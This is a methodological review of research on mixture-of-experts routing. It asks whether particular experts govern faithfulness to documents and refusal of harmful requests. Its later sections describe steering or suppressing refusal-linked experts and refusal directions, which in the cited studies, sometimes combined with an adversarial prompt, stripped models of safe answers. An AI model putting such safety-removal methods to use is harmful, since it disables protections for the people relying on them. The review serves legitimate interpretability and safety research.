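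A test without documents would help to separate the two. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), which examines the side effects of steering, tests whether models can still answer questions from memory when given no document. It also tests whether steering for faithfulness makes a model easier to mislead with spurious text. Fayyaz and colleagues report neither test. Their control, MCTest, also uses questions about a text in the prompt, so a model that had lost most of its factual knowledge could still do well on it.

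*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) provides a better contrast for finding the experts. It uses prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of Italy, and sorts the answers by whether they follow the prompt, the model's training or neither. Researchers could compare which experts run in the first two groups, since the prompts in both contain a document and only the model's use of it differs. They would probably find a difference, because *MemoReason* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model's internal activations predicted which source it would use in such conflicts, and the router takes those activations as input. This difference would show only that the choice of experts predicts which source the model uses. Researchers would need to switch the experts off to test whether they affect that choice.

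### An earlier study with smaller effects

Before SteerMoE, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2024) also compared prompts with and without retrieved documents, using two Mixtral models, in *Unveiling and Consulting Core Experts in Retrieval-Augmented MoE-based LLMs*. They padded the shorter prompts to match the longer ones and recorded expert activations only at the last token, which their template kept the same across prompts. In Mixtral-8x7B, they then forced the experts linked to retrieved documents to run with extra weight and blocked those linked to prompts without documents.

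The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two sets of questions with retrieved documents, 1,000 from PopQA and 300 from RGBqa.

| Change | PopQA | RGBqa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.7 | 89.3 |
| Strengthen the linked experts | 52.2 | 90.7 |
| Strengthen random experts | 50.0 | 88.0 |
| Inhibit the linked experts | 49.3 | 87.0 |
| Inhibit random experts | 47.6 | 83.0 |

The improvements amount to 15 questions in PopQA and four in RGBqa. Zhou, Nie and colleagues varied the number of experts and reported the best result, so gains this small could be due to chance. Inhibiting random experts did more harm than inhibiting the linked ones. They attribute this to the random sets including experts that the model needs for everything. They conclude that the linked experts play only a limited role.

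The larger effects that Fayyaz and colleagues found in the same model are consistent with this. They altered 110 experts and tested the model on documents that contradicted its memory. Documents in PopQA and RGBqa mostly support the correct answer, so a model that already reads them competently has less room to improve.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues also used the routing at the last token to predict whether a document contained the answer. The main objection doesn't apply to this comparison, because both sides had documents. In the larger model, Mixtral-8x22B, with experts chosen from 50 examples, the predictions were right 91% of the time when the alternative was an unrelated document, but only 71% of the time when it was a document on the same subject that lacked the answer (guessing would give 50%). Routing therefore reflects something about a document's content as well as its presence, though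 much of that seems to be whether the document and the question share a subject.

### Retraining the router

Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, change the router before counting how often it selects each expert. They argue that counts from an ordinary router can mislead because load balancing pushes it to spread tokens evenly, so it may not choose the experts best at using a document.

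Their method, Router Lens, first trains the routers of all layers on questions with documents, while every other parameter, including those of the experts, stays fixed. It then runs the training questions through the model again and computes a context-dependence ratio for each expert:

$$r_i = \frac{f_{i,1} + f_{i,2} + \dots + f_{i,N_s}}{k N_s}$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of examples, $f_{i,j}$ is the share of example $j$'s tokens on which expert $i$ runs, and $k$ is the number of experts that run per token. Suppose a layer has four experts, two run per token, and one expert runs on 60 of 100 tokens in one example and 10 of 50 in another. Its ratio is (0.6 + 0.2)/(2 × 2) = 0.2, slightly below the 0.25 it would have if all four experts ran equally often. In each layer, Bai and colleagues label the experts with the highest ratios "context-faithful".

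Retraining the router alone had a large effect. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer before and after retraining. The documents in NQ-Swap and ConfiQA contain altered facts.

| Model | SQuAD | NQ-Swap | ConfiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.6 → 80.5 | 28.1 → 76.4 | 38.7 → 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.2 → 83.6 | 27.4 → 82.2 | 19.1 → 75.3 |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 45.8 → 80.5 | 42.8 → 71.7 | 38.6 → 65.7 |
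| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 → 49.6 | 16.3 → 64.1 | 12.3 → 67.6 |

Part of this improvement probably comes from learning to give short answers. The reference answers are brief phrases, so a correct answer given in a full sentence doesn't count as an exact match. On SQuAD, OLMoE initially scored 49.4 on a looser measure based on overlapping words, nearly twice its exact-match score.

After Bai and colleagues trained OLMoE, its score on CounterFact, a set of simple questions with false statements as context, rose from 24.1% to 100%. They take this as strong evidence for context-faithful experts, because the task needs no complex reasoning. Yet Fayyaz and colleagues found that a slightly later version of OLMoE followed the document on 97% of MQuAKE questions without any steering. The tasks differ, but OLMoE seems unlikely to ignore a false statement three times out of four in one and almost never in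 the other. Bai and colleagues also had a language model judge answers more leniently for some of the trained models, but not for the untrained ones, so we cannot say how much of the gain is due to answer format.

Router Lens avoids the problem with SteerMoE's pairs because all its prompts include documents. On NQ-Swap and ConfiQA, the training rewards the document's answer over the remembered one, which is the right distinction. SQuAD is less informative because the answer in the passage is usually also true.

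But Router Lens has no baseline for comparison when it counts experts, so an expert that runs on nearly all text would have a high ratio and be classed as context-faithful. Comparing the counts with the same router's choices on questions without documents would remove such experts.

Bai and colleagues tested the chosen experts by setting their weights to zero in the retrained models. Exact matches on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM. Removing the same number of experts favoured by the original router did less harm. We would expect this whatever the experts do, since the retrained model depends most on the experts its router now chooses most often. The test shows that the model depends on these experts for this task, but it does not include a task without documents, where removing them might be equally harmful.

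Bai and colleagues also retrained routers for one task that needs no document. MemoTrap tests whether a model repeats memorised text when it shouldn't. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 89.0% in OLMoE and from 63.5% to 86.4% in MiniCPM. They present this as a sign that the method is widely useful, but it also weakens their inference that a gain from retraining reveals experts for context, because retraining may produce a comparable gain on almost any task. MemoTrap is not a clear-cut counterexample, though, since resisting memorised text somewhat resembles preferring a document to memory.

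Router Lens results may also not describe a model as its developers released it, because the retrained router may send tokens to experts that the original router would not have chosen. The experts' parameters stay fixed, so the gains do show that existing experts, in some combination, can already do most of what the task requires. But the ratio only identifies experts that could serve a behaviour, and the question of specialisation is usually about which experts the released model uses for it.

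### Attention to the answer

Bai and colleagues also studied how the retrained models make better use of documents. An expert can't access the passage directly, but it can change a token's hidden state, which attention in later layers uses to select earlier tokens to draw on.

To measure this, they added up the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the document. If $\alpha_i$ is this sum for example $i$ at layer $\ell$, averaged over the parallel attention mechanisms in the layer, the context attention gain is

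$$\text{CAG}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N_s} \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \frac{\alpha_{i}^{\text{retrained}} - \alpha_{i}^{\text{original}}}{\alpha_{i}^{\text{original}}}$$

If 20% of the last token's attention went to the document in the original model and 26% after retraining, the relative gain would be 30%. A second measure calculates the same gain for attention to only the answer's tokens within the document.

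On NQ-Swap, both measures rose in the middle and late layers of OLMoE and MiniCPM. In one example, which the original OLMoE got wrong, the correct answer was "1964". The retrained model attended more to the passage and to that year at layer 6, and even more at layer 12. Bai and colleagues suggest that the experts make the model "think twice", attending first to the whole document in the middle layers and then to the crucial words in the later ones. The probability of the correct answer also rose in the later layers.

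When they retrained the routers of different numbers of layers, the gain in attention to the answer had a correlation of 0.95 with the gain in accuracy. This does not establish that attention caused the improvement, because both tend to rise as training covers more layers. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the context-faithful experts, since it compares a retrained model with one that was not retrained. Any successful training on such questions would probably increase attention to the answer, and the paper does not repeat the measurement for models trained in the usual way. To support the stronger claim, researchers would have to remove the chosen experts and show that attention to the answer falls while attention elsewhere does not.

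### Training only the chosen experts

Router Lens is also the first stage of a training method called context-faithful expert fine-tuning. The second stage trains only the chosen experts, which in OLMoE means adjusting 0.5 billion parameters instead of 6.9 billion.

Bai and colleagues compared their method with training the whole model, using four models and five sets of questions. Their method had a higher exact-match score in 17 of the 20 comparisons, tied in one and had a lower score in two. On NQ-Swap, OLMoE scored 90.5% with their method and 88.3% with full training. Most of the differences were between one and three points.

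This result fits the idea that the chosen experts are especially important for using documents, but a simpler explanation is that training fewer parameters often reduces overfitting. Any small set of frequently used experts might then do as well. The paper includes one informative baseline, an existing method that picks experts using the original router. Context-faithful expert fine-tuning beat it in 17 of 20 comparisons, but by only 0.8 points on average across all 20. Identifying experts with a retrained router therefore adds little to choosing them with the original one.

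The number of experts trained also seems to matter little. Training one expert per layer in OLMoE gave 87.5% on NQ-Swap, training eight gave 90.5% and training 32 gave 88.1%. Since training one expert in each of 16 layers comes close to the best result, these experts probably learn much of what they need from the training itself.

The method's clearest advantage is that the model forgets less. Bai and colleagues trained on NQ-Swap and then measured accuracy on MMLU, where the model has no document and must rely on the knowledge stored in its weights.

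| Model | Before | Full training | Chosen experts only | Router only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 50.5 | 32.1 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 55.7 | 46.0 | 54.1 | 55.5 |

The last column shows that a change in routing can make a model follow documents much more closely with little loss of general knowledge. It is unknown whether the same is true of SteerMoE, because it switches experts off by a fixed rule, while Router Lens learns new choices for each token.

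### Where the two methods place these experts

Fayyaz and colleagues found that the experts with the largest risk differences were mostly in the middle layers. They contrast this with the early and late layers, which earlier work linked to vocabulary, and conclude that high-level traits arise mainly in the middle of a model. A less interesting explanation for the early layers is that attention has had few opportunities there to add information from the passage to the question's tokens, so the routing of those tokens can't differ much between the two prompts. Almost any property of the preceding text would show the same pattern.

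Router Lens cannot confirm or refute this, because it picks the same number of experts in every layer. Its evidence about depth comes from retraining one router at a time. In OLMoE, retraining the router of a single early layer substantially improved results on NQ-Swap. This doesn't show that the relevant experts are in that layer, because choosing different experts there affects all later layers.

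In MiniCPM, retraining any single layer's router brought almost no improvement, and Bai and colleagues saw gains only when they retrained several. They suggest that each routing choice matters less in MiniCPM because it has 8 experts per layer, compared with OLMoE's 64. Another possible reason is that MiniCPM's developers created its experts by upcycling, and swapping experts that still resemble one another would change little.

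Nobody has reported whether the two methods select the same experts, although both papers study OLMoE and use SQuAD. Router Lens selects eight experts in each of OLMoE's 16 layers, or 128 of 1,024. Taking the eight experts per layer with the most positive risk differences, in the same release of the model, would give a second set of 128, and the two sets would share about 16 experts by chance. A much larger overlap would suggest that both methods detect a property of the experts themselves, while an overlap near 16 would mean that "context-faithful" refers to a different set of experts in each paper.

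## Whether routing changes when a model refuses

Two teams have reached opposite conclusions about whether a model uses different experts when it refuses. Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that the router treats safety as its own "task" and assigns it a small set of experts. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that routing is "largely topic-driven" and changes little between refusing and complying. Both teams used teacher forcing, feeding the model a prewritten answer and recording which experts ran.

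### Stock refusals and harmful answers

Fayyaz and colleagues used BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers that people have labelled for harm, to look for refusal experts. They took questions with harmful answers and made a second version of each, replacing the answer with a refusal. They computed each expert's risk difference over the answer tokens. A positive value means the expert runs more often in refusals than in harmful answers.

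In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest routing differences are around 60 percentage points towards refusals and 40 towards harmful answers. They were about 20 points in either direction in the faithfulness experiment, but that experiment compared identical question tokens, while here the words differ as well as the behaviour. The refusals come from a list of only 12 sentences, such as "I'm afraid I can't assist with that", so using more questions adds no new refusal wording.

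An expert that responds only to vocabulary can still show a large risk difference between refusals and harmful answers. Suppose an expert runs only on the words "sorry", "can't" and "assist", wherever they occur. In a 12-token refusal that contains each of them once, it runs on 25% of the tokens. If the three words make up 1% of the tokens in harmful answers, its risk difference is 24 percentage points.

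Fayyaz and colleagues also recorded which tokens activate the 50 experts most strongly linked to refusal in Qwen3-30B-A3B. "Sorry" activated 45 of them. An average token would activate about three, because the model runs 384 of its 6,144 experts for each token. The researchers take this as a sign that the experts are interpretable, but experts that specialise in the vocabulary of apology would give the same result. The link to refusal could also reflect position, because a stock refusal ends after one sentence, while a harmful answer may go on for paragraphs. An expert that runs at the start of any answer would be active for a larger share of the refusal, and so would appear linked to it.

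Even so, individual words probably don't explain the whole difference. To reach a difference of 60 points, an expert must run on at least 60% of the tokens in refusals, which include common words such as "I", "with" and "that". An expert that responded only to individual words would run on these in harmful answers too. The surrounding sentence must therefore affect which experts run, though this could be due to its polite, first-person phrasing. Fayyaz and colleagues also report that steering experts found with English text changes how often GPT-OSS-120B refuses in Italian and Thai, which a preference for English words wouldn't explain.

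As with faithfulness, the experts with the largest differences are mostly in the middle layers, though the concentration is moderate. If the top fifth of experts were spread evenly, each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B would have about 26 of them, and every layer has between 10 and 40. But routing in the middle layers also reflects ordinary differences in meaning. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that use the same word, either in the same sense or in different senses. Models routed to fewer of the same experts when the senses differed, and the gap widened in the middle layers. A refusal differs in meaning from a set of harmful instructions, so we would expect their routing to differ in these layers even if no expert specialised in refusing.

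### The case for teacher forcing

Fayyaz and colleagues accept that a model may route tokens differently when it writes freely. They reply that safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so teacher forcing is often the only practical way to get both halves of a pair. They add that steering the experts they found does change the model's behaviour, and that the same method would work on answers a model wrote itself, if someone collected and labelled them.

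Harmful answers are hard to elicit, but this affects only one half of each pair. These models readily refuse most harmful requests, so the team could have recorded the models' refusals, which would probably have varied more than 12 stock sentences. Steering worked, which is evidence that some of the chosen experts influence refusals, but it doesn't show whether the router picks them because the model is refusing or because the answer contains "sorry".

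Teacher forcing could also hide a real difference in routing. A model given a harmful answer it would never have written may still be in the state that normally leads it to refuse. Its routing would then differ less between the two answers than between actually refusing and actually complying. This limitation applies equally to the evidence on the other side.

### Comparing a change of response with a change of topic

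Zhang and colleagues ask whether routing changes more with the response or with the topic. They compare the routing of two texts using two measures. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the router's probabilities for tokens at the same position in each text, averaged over tokens and layers. The second is the top-8 overlap. They add up each expert's routing weight over all the tokens of a text, take the eight experts with the most weight in each layer, and count how many of these the two texts share, averaged over layers.

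In the first experiment, three models processed a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request. For comparison, they also processed pairs of refusals to different harmful requests. Two sets of eight experts chosen at random from a layer of $E$ experts would have $8 \times 8 / E$ experts in common on average.

| Model | Overlap: refusal and compliance, same request | Overlap: refusals of different requests | Overlap by chance | Divergence: same request | Divergence: different requests |
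|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.92 | 5.34 | 2.0 | 0.0434 | 0.2466 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.18 | 6.71 | 0.5 | 0.0135 | 0.3491 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 7.84 | 5.79 | 1.0 | 0.0054 | 0.0309 |

In all three models, two refusals share fewer experts than a refusal and a compliant answer do. This is the strongest evidence against a separate route for safety, because if the router sent refusals along their own path, two refusals should share more experts.

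A refusal and a compliant answer to the same request, however, share a surprisingly high 90% to 99% of their most-used experts. In the comparison of competition solutions described earlier, two solutions to the same problem by different writers shared only about 60%. Even more oddly, in Qwen3-30B-A3B the divergence between two refusals is 26 times as large as that between a refusal and a compliant answer, even though two refusals often begin alike and a refusal and a compliant answer usually have different words at each position. Zhang and colleagues don't give the wording or length of the answers, which makes this hard to explain. *RARE* reports the same figures but was written by nearly the same team, so it doesn't count as a replication.

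The experiment also doesn't compare compliant answers to different requests. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, refusals of different requests share 6.71 of their top eight experts, far more than the 0.5 expected by chance. If compliant answers shared only four, refusals would have a good deal of routing in common after all. But if compliant answers also shared between six and seven, the 6.71 would come from experts that run on almost any text.

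### An instruction to refuse

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues prefixed harmless coding and translation requests with fixed text designed to make the model refuse. They measured routing only on the tokens of the request, not the prefix.

| Comparison | Divergence | Top-8 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Coding requests, with and without the prefix | 0.0098 | 7.04 |
| Translation requests, with and without the prefix | 0.0346 | 7.68 |
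| Coding and translation requests, both with the prefix | 0.3379 | 2.93 |

The prefix changed routing far less than the task did. But the first two rows compare the same words in two contexts, while the last row compares different words. The coding requests came from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and the translation requests came from a Cherokee–English collection. The two sets must share very few words, and may not even share a script, so the 0.3379 reflects differences in vocabulary and language as well as topic. Two English questions about different subjects would have made a fairer comparison.

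In *RARE*, the routing divergence between coding and translation requests is 0.4149 without the prefix, so giving both the same instruction to refuse brings their routing closer together. This slightly supports the view that experts specialise in behaviours, but any shared prefix might have the same effect. Testing a neutral prefix of equal length would show how much of the change comes from the instruction to refuse.

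This experiment measures routing while the model processes a request, before it has refused. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the prefix worked. Similar routing over a prompt is also weak evidence about routing in the answer, since routing in GPT-OSS-20B's later layers can diverge only once the model starts generating its answer.

### Harmful intent with the topic held fixed

Zhang and colleagues also rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones on a similar topic. The average divergence between a request and its rewritten version was 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 for random pairs of harmful requests and 0.2282 for random pairs of harmless ones. They call the effect of intent modest.

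The change in routing looks larger when measured by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which behaves like a distance, whereas the divergence itself behaves more like a squared distance. The square root is about 0.32 for the rewritten pairs and 0.48 to 0.49 for the random ones. By this measure, rewriting a request to remove its harmful intent changes the routing about two-thirds as much as replacing it with an unrelated request.

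We can't attribute all of this movement to intent, because the rewriting also changed the topic, and a router that ignored intent could still respond to that change. In the closest of the seven example pairs the team lists, a request about stealing someone's identity becomes one about obtaining a legal identity. In a looser pair, a request for ways to deceive a boss becomes a request for help getting a good job. In another, plans to turn a city into ruins become plans to build a beautiful one.

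The published figures don't show how much of the 0.1006 divergence comes from wording alone, because they lack a baseline comparing two harmless wordings of the same request. If two such wordings had a divergence of 0.09, intent would add almost nothing. If their divergence were only 0.02, most of the 0.1006 would come from the change of intent and topic.

*Routing in Sparsely-gated Language Models responds to Context* (2024) comes closest to providing such a baseline. It traced routing on pairs of texts rated for similarity, and found that words in similar contexts went to the same experts more consistently than words in dissimilar ones. The effect was stronger in models with more experts, so a paraphrase baseline for Mixtral, which has 8 experts per layer, would probably not suit Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128. Zhang and colleagues do not name the model behind the 0.1006 figure, which makes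 it even harder to choose a suitable baseline.

### Counting experts on harmful and harmless prompts

Other researchers have compared harmful and harmless prompts without matching them. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* sorts all 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B by how often the router picks them for ten prompts of each kind. It classes 216 as shared, 22 as favouring harmless prompts and 18 as favouring harmful ones. The router spreads tokens widely for both kinds of prompt, and 80% of the routing goes to 174 experts for harmful prompts and 176 for harmless ones.

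The author's definition of a "shared" expert is broad. The author divided each expert's count by the total for its layer and called the expert shared if the results for harmless and harmful prompts differed by less than 0.05. Because Mixtral runs two experts per token, a gap of 0.05 means a difference of 10 percentage points in the share of tokens on which an expert runs. An expert that ran on 20% of the tokens in harmless prompts and 29% in harmful ones would therefore count as shared. Fayyaz and colleagues would record a risk difference of 9 percentage points for the same expert.

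The 40 experts outside this category may not all reflect a real difference either. The author chose the thresholds after inspecting the scores, and ten prompts contain few tokens. Suppose that each group has 150 tokens and an expert runs on a quarter of them. If the tokens were independent, the difference between the groups would have a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{150}} = 0.05$$

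or 5 points. About 12 of the 256 experts would then differ by 10 points or more purely by chance. The real number would be higher, because neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts. Splitting 20 harmless prompts at random into two groups would give a direct estimate.

These counts also reflect harmful requests more than refusals. In two separate runs on 100 harmful prompts, the unmodified Mixtral refused only 24 in one and 34 in the other. If it refused the ten prompts in the routing analysis at a similar rate, most of the "harmful" routing comes from requests it went on to answer.

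Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, used a larger sample of 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts. They recorded the highest-scoring expert in each layer for the last five tokens of each prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B and OLMoE, the router picked most experts about equally often for both kinds of prompt, but it picked a few much more often for one kind than the other. The pattern in Mixtral was more varied. In chat models, the last tokens are often the markers that close a user's message, which are the same in every prompt. If that is true here, vocabulary cannot explain the differences, but topic still could, because the hidden state at those tokens carries information about the whole request.

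Marbut and colleagues doubt that these few experts amount to a safety system. GPT-OSS-20B runs four experts per token. They found that the top-ranked expert has only 1.1 times the weight of the fourth, so counting only the top one leaves out most of the routing weight. When they counted all four, the entropy of the routing frequencies, a measure of how evenly the model uses its experts, rose by 38%. They conclude that the apparent concentration in a few safety experts largely disappears.

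The entropy figure is not enough to support that conclusion. Counting four experts per token instead of one will usually spread the counts over more experts, whether or not any of them respond to harm. Entropy also measures how evenly the model uses its experts, but the question is how much that use differs between two kinds of prompt. Fayyaz and colleagues counted all the experts that ran and still found large differences, though the texts they compared also used different words.

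Another figure from Marbut and colleagues conflicts with the evidence from Zhang and colleagues. Marbut and colleagues report that the four chosen experts hold just 15% of the router's probability, when an even split across 32 experts would give them 12.5%. With probabilities that flat, replacing all four experts would produce a divergence of only about 0.002, but Zhang and colleagues report a divergence of 0.2466 between refusals in the same model. The two teams seem to have computed the probabilities differently, so their results may not be directly comparable.

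Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts they found may detect harmful requests without producing the refusal. Their comparison can't separate detection from refusal, because harmful prompts are also the ones a model usually refuses.

### How far the findings are compatible

Fayyaz and colleagues search for the experts that change most, while Zhang and colleagues average over all experts. A few experts can change a lot while the average barely changes.

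| Expert | Runs in the compliant answer | Runs in the refusal | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of tokens | 70% of tokens | +50 points |
| 2 | 70% | 20% | −50 points |
| 3 to 8 | 40% each | 40% each | 0 |
| 9 to 32 | about 3% each | about 3% each | 0 |

If the chosen experts have equal weights, experts 1 to 8 are the eight most used in both answers, so the top-8 overlap is 8 out of 8 even though two risk differences are 50 points. The overlap depends only on which experts are in the top eight, so it doesn't reflect changes in how often those experts run.

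The divergence would increase, but averaging over tokens and layers makes the increase small. Expert 1 replaces expert 2 on half of the tokens. If we count only the experts that run, replacing one of four equally weighted experts gives a divergence of 0.25, so the average for this layer is 0.125. If eight of the model's 24 layers changed this way and the rest stayed the same, the average for the whole model would be 0.042. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.0434. Their result is therefore consistent with 16 experts each changing by 50 percentage points in how often they run, with eight of them running more often when the model refuses.

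The overlap figures that Zhang and colleagues report in *RARE* also allow for some experts dropping out of the top eight. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an overlap of 7.18 out of eight means that 0.82 experts per layer change on average, or about 39 across 48 layers. By comparison, Fayyaz and colleagues switched on only 15 experts to steer an earlier release of that model towards safer answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not exclude behavior-associated experts".

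So both teams can be right about what they measured. Topic and its vocabulary could determine most of the routing, while a few dozen experts still run more or less often depending on the response.

They disagree about what to call this arrangement. Calling refusal a "task" with its own small network of experts suggests that refusals share a route whatever their subject. But if we trust the figures, a refusal's routing is more like that of a compliant answer to the same request than that of a refusal on another subject. The figures are still compatible with a weaker claim, that topic mostly determines the route and refusing shifts the use of some experts.

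It is unclear whether those shifts come from the refusal itself or from its wording. Zhang and colleagues could investigate this with their existing recordings by listing each expert's risk difference between the refusals and the compliant answers instead of averaging over experts. If the same experts stood out across requests on unrelated subjects, and in refusals without an apology, vocabulary would be a much less likely explanation.

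## Whether particular experts produce the refusal

Whatever explains the shifts in routing, testing whether experts help produce refusals requires either changing the model and counting refusals again or measuring what each part of the model adds to the hidden state.

### Promoting experts linked to refusal

Fayyaz and colleagues applied their steering rule to the experts that run more often in refusals than in harmful answers. To make the models safer, they switched on 15 of these experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 20 in Mixtral and five in each of the other four models. They tested the models on four sets of harmful requests, one of which puts 60 requests inside a known adversarial prompt. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, classified the answers. The table gives the percentage classified as safe before and after steering.

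| Model | Adversarial prompt | TDC2023 | MaliciousInstruct | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7 → 27 | 98 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| OLMoE | 97 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 93 → 97 | 99 → 98 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
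| Mixtral-8x7B | 12 → 17 | 74 → 77 | 66 → 80 | 82 → 86 |

In 18 of the 24 comparisons, at least 97% of the answers were safe before steering, so steering could raise the score by at most 3 points. The other six scores all rose, by 3 to 20 points. The largest gain, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, was 12 more safe answers to the 60 adversarial requests.

Four of those six scores come from Mixtral, where switching on 20 experts is a large change because the model runs only two experts per layer. Steering could determine one of those two experts in as many as 20 of its 32 layers. Fayyaz and colleagues don't report results for switching on random experts, and Llama Guard would probably also class a confused or evasive answer as safe. Some of the gain could therefore come from disrupting the model rather than from the particular experts chosen.

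They also gave the models 100 harmless requests that contain alarming verbs, such as "How to capture precious moments?" All six models answered every request in every condition. An expert that steering switches on runs for every token of every text, so if the promoted experts produced refusals by themselves, we would expect the steered models to refuse some harmless requests too. These experts seem more likely to strengthen a refusal that other parts of the model have already begun, although five experts may also be too few to cause a refusal when nothing else in the model would lead to one.

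Steering in the opposite direction made every model less safe. On ordinary harmful requests, Mixtral's scores fell by up to 41 points, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell by no more than three. Combining the steering with the adversarial prompt had a far larger effect, taking GPT-OSS-120B from 100% safe answers to none. The GPT-OSS models therefore mostly still refuse ordinary harmful requests without the experts most strongly linked to refusal. Those experts seem to matter most when the prompt is already pushing the model to comply.

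### The comparison with random experts

Fayyaz and colleagues tested whether their choice of experts in GPT-OSS-120B mattered. When they altered the 100 experts they had chosen, none of the model's answers to 50 AdvBench requests were safe. All 50 answers remained safe when they instead altered any of three random sets of 100 experts, or the 100 that their method ranked lowest.

The last figure may not be due to steering alone. In the paper's main results for the same model and number of requests, steering alone left 90% of answers safe, and the share fell to 0% only when the researchers added an adversarial prompt. The paper doesn't state whether every row of the control used that prompt or only the row for the chosen experts. If every row did, the control is strong, because the answers stayed safe despite both the prompt and the loss of 100 random experts. If only the row for the chosen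 experts did, the fair comparison is 90% safe answers against 100%, a difference of five requests.

The random sets also weren't matched for how often their experts run. In GPT-OSS-120B, 100 random experts account for about three of the 144 expert choices per token. If the 100 chosen experts each ran on a third of the tokens in refusals, they would account for 33 choices, and suppressing them would alter about ten times as much of the computation. A random set with the same total activity might have weakened refusals as well.

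Suppressing safety-linked experts may also damage other abilities. In *RARE*, Zhang and colleagues used SteerMoE to suppress refusal in six models, and average accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.8% to 64.5%. It fell to 50.1% with *SAFEx*, a 2025 method from Lai, Liao and colleagues for finding and masking safety experts. Zhang and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own, and may not have tuned them as carefully as the original developers would have. But a loss of this size would not show up in the fluency scores that Fayyaz and colleagues used as a control, since a model can write fluently while giving wrong answers.

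### The refusal direction

A second kind of evidence starts from the hidden state. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the hidden states of dense models tracks whether they refuse, and that changing the hidden states along it changes how often they do. To find this refusal direction at layer $\ell$, researchers subtract the average hidden state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones:

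$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{harmless}}$$

If each hidden state had two numbers, and these averaged (2, 1) on harmful prompts and (0.5, 1) on harmless ones, the refusal direction would be the difference, (1.5, 0).

Each layer adds its results to the hidden state, and an average of sums is the sum of the averages. The direction therefore splits exactly into the contributions of earlier steps:

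$$v_\ell = v_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{\ell} (a_m + e_m)$$

Here $v_0$ is the difference in the tokens' initial vectors. The terms $a_m$ and $e_m$ are the differences between harmful and harmless prompts in the average output of layer $m$'s attention step and of its experts, respectively. One could therefore measure how much of the refusal direction comes from experts, though none of the studies described here reports the full sum.

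### How much of the signal one expert carries

Marbut and colleagues compared the refusal direction of a whole layer with directions taken from individual experts. For every expert in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE, they computed the same difference of averages from that expert's output alone. They then tested how strongly each direction affected the models' refusals of 100 harmful requests. If a single expert produces the refusal, its direction should work as well as the whole layer's.

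They ran the comparison in two ways. In the "free" version, they could take the expert direction from any layer, while in the "fixed" version they had to take it from the layer where the whole-layer direction worked best. The third column of the table gives the requests the models answered as a percentage of those they answered with the whole-layer direction. The last column gives the same percentage after subtracting the requests that the unmodified models answered.

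| Source of the direction | Location | Share of the whole-layer effect | Share after subtracting the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | Free | 78% | about 73% |
| All chosen experts in a layer | Free | 78% | about 72% |
| One expert | Fixed | 54% | about 45% |
| All chosen experts in a layer | Fixed | 61% | about 48% |

The subtraction matters because the unmodified OLMoE already answered half of the harmful requests. It also shows that the models differ too much for an average of 54% to describe any of them. In the fixed version, a single expert accounts for about 93% of the whole-layer effect in OLMoE, about 45% in GPT-OSS-20B and none of it in Mixtral.

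Refusals can fall even where the figure is low, because the calculation counts only full answers. GPT-4o sorted the responses into refusals, full answers and responses that were neither, such as incoherent text. With the fixed single-expert direction, GPT-OSS-20B refused 3% of requests, compared with 9% under the whole-layer direction, but 59% of its responses were neither refusals nor answers. In Mixtral, where the effect appears to be zero, refusals fell from 80% to 48% and were replaced by responses that were neither. The expert directions therefore disrupt refusal more than the low figures indicate, but they also disrupt the rest of the response.

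The high figures don't show that one expert produces the refusal either. All the experts in a layer read the same hidden state, which already contains the refusal direction, so many of them should return different vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. Marbut and colleagues also recorded each expert's output on every prompt, including prompts that the router would have sent elsewhere. An expert could therefore yield an effective direction even if the router seldom picks it for harmful requests. The result shows that one expert's output can contain most of the refusal signal, but not whether the model relies on that expert.

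The single-expert direction was considerably more effective when the search covered many layers instead of one. The signal in an expert's output is evidently easiest to find at a different layer from the one where it is strongest in the hidden state as a whole. Marbut and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal is distributed over several layers and experts. Part of the improvement could also come from the wider search, which had more chances to find an effective direction.

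### Safety instructions widen the gap

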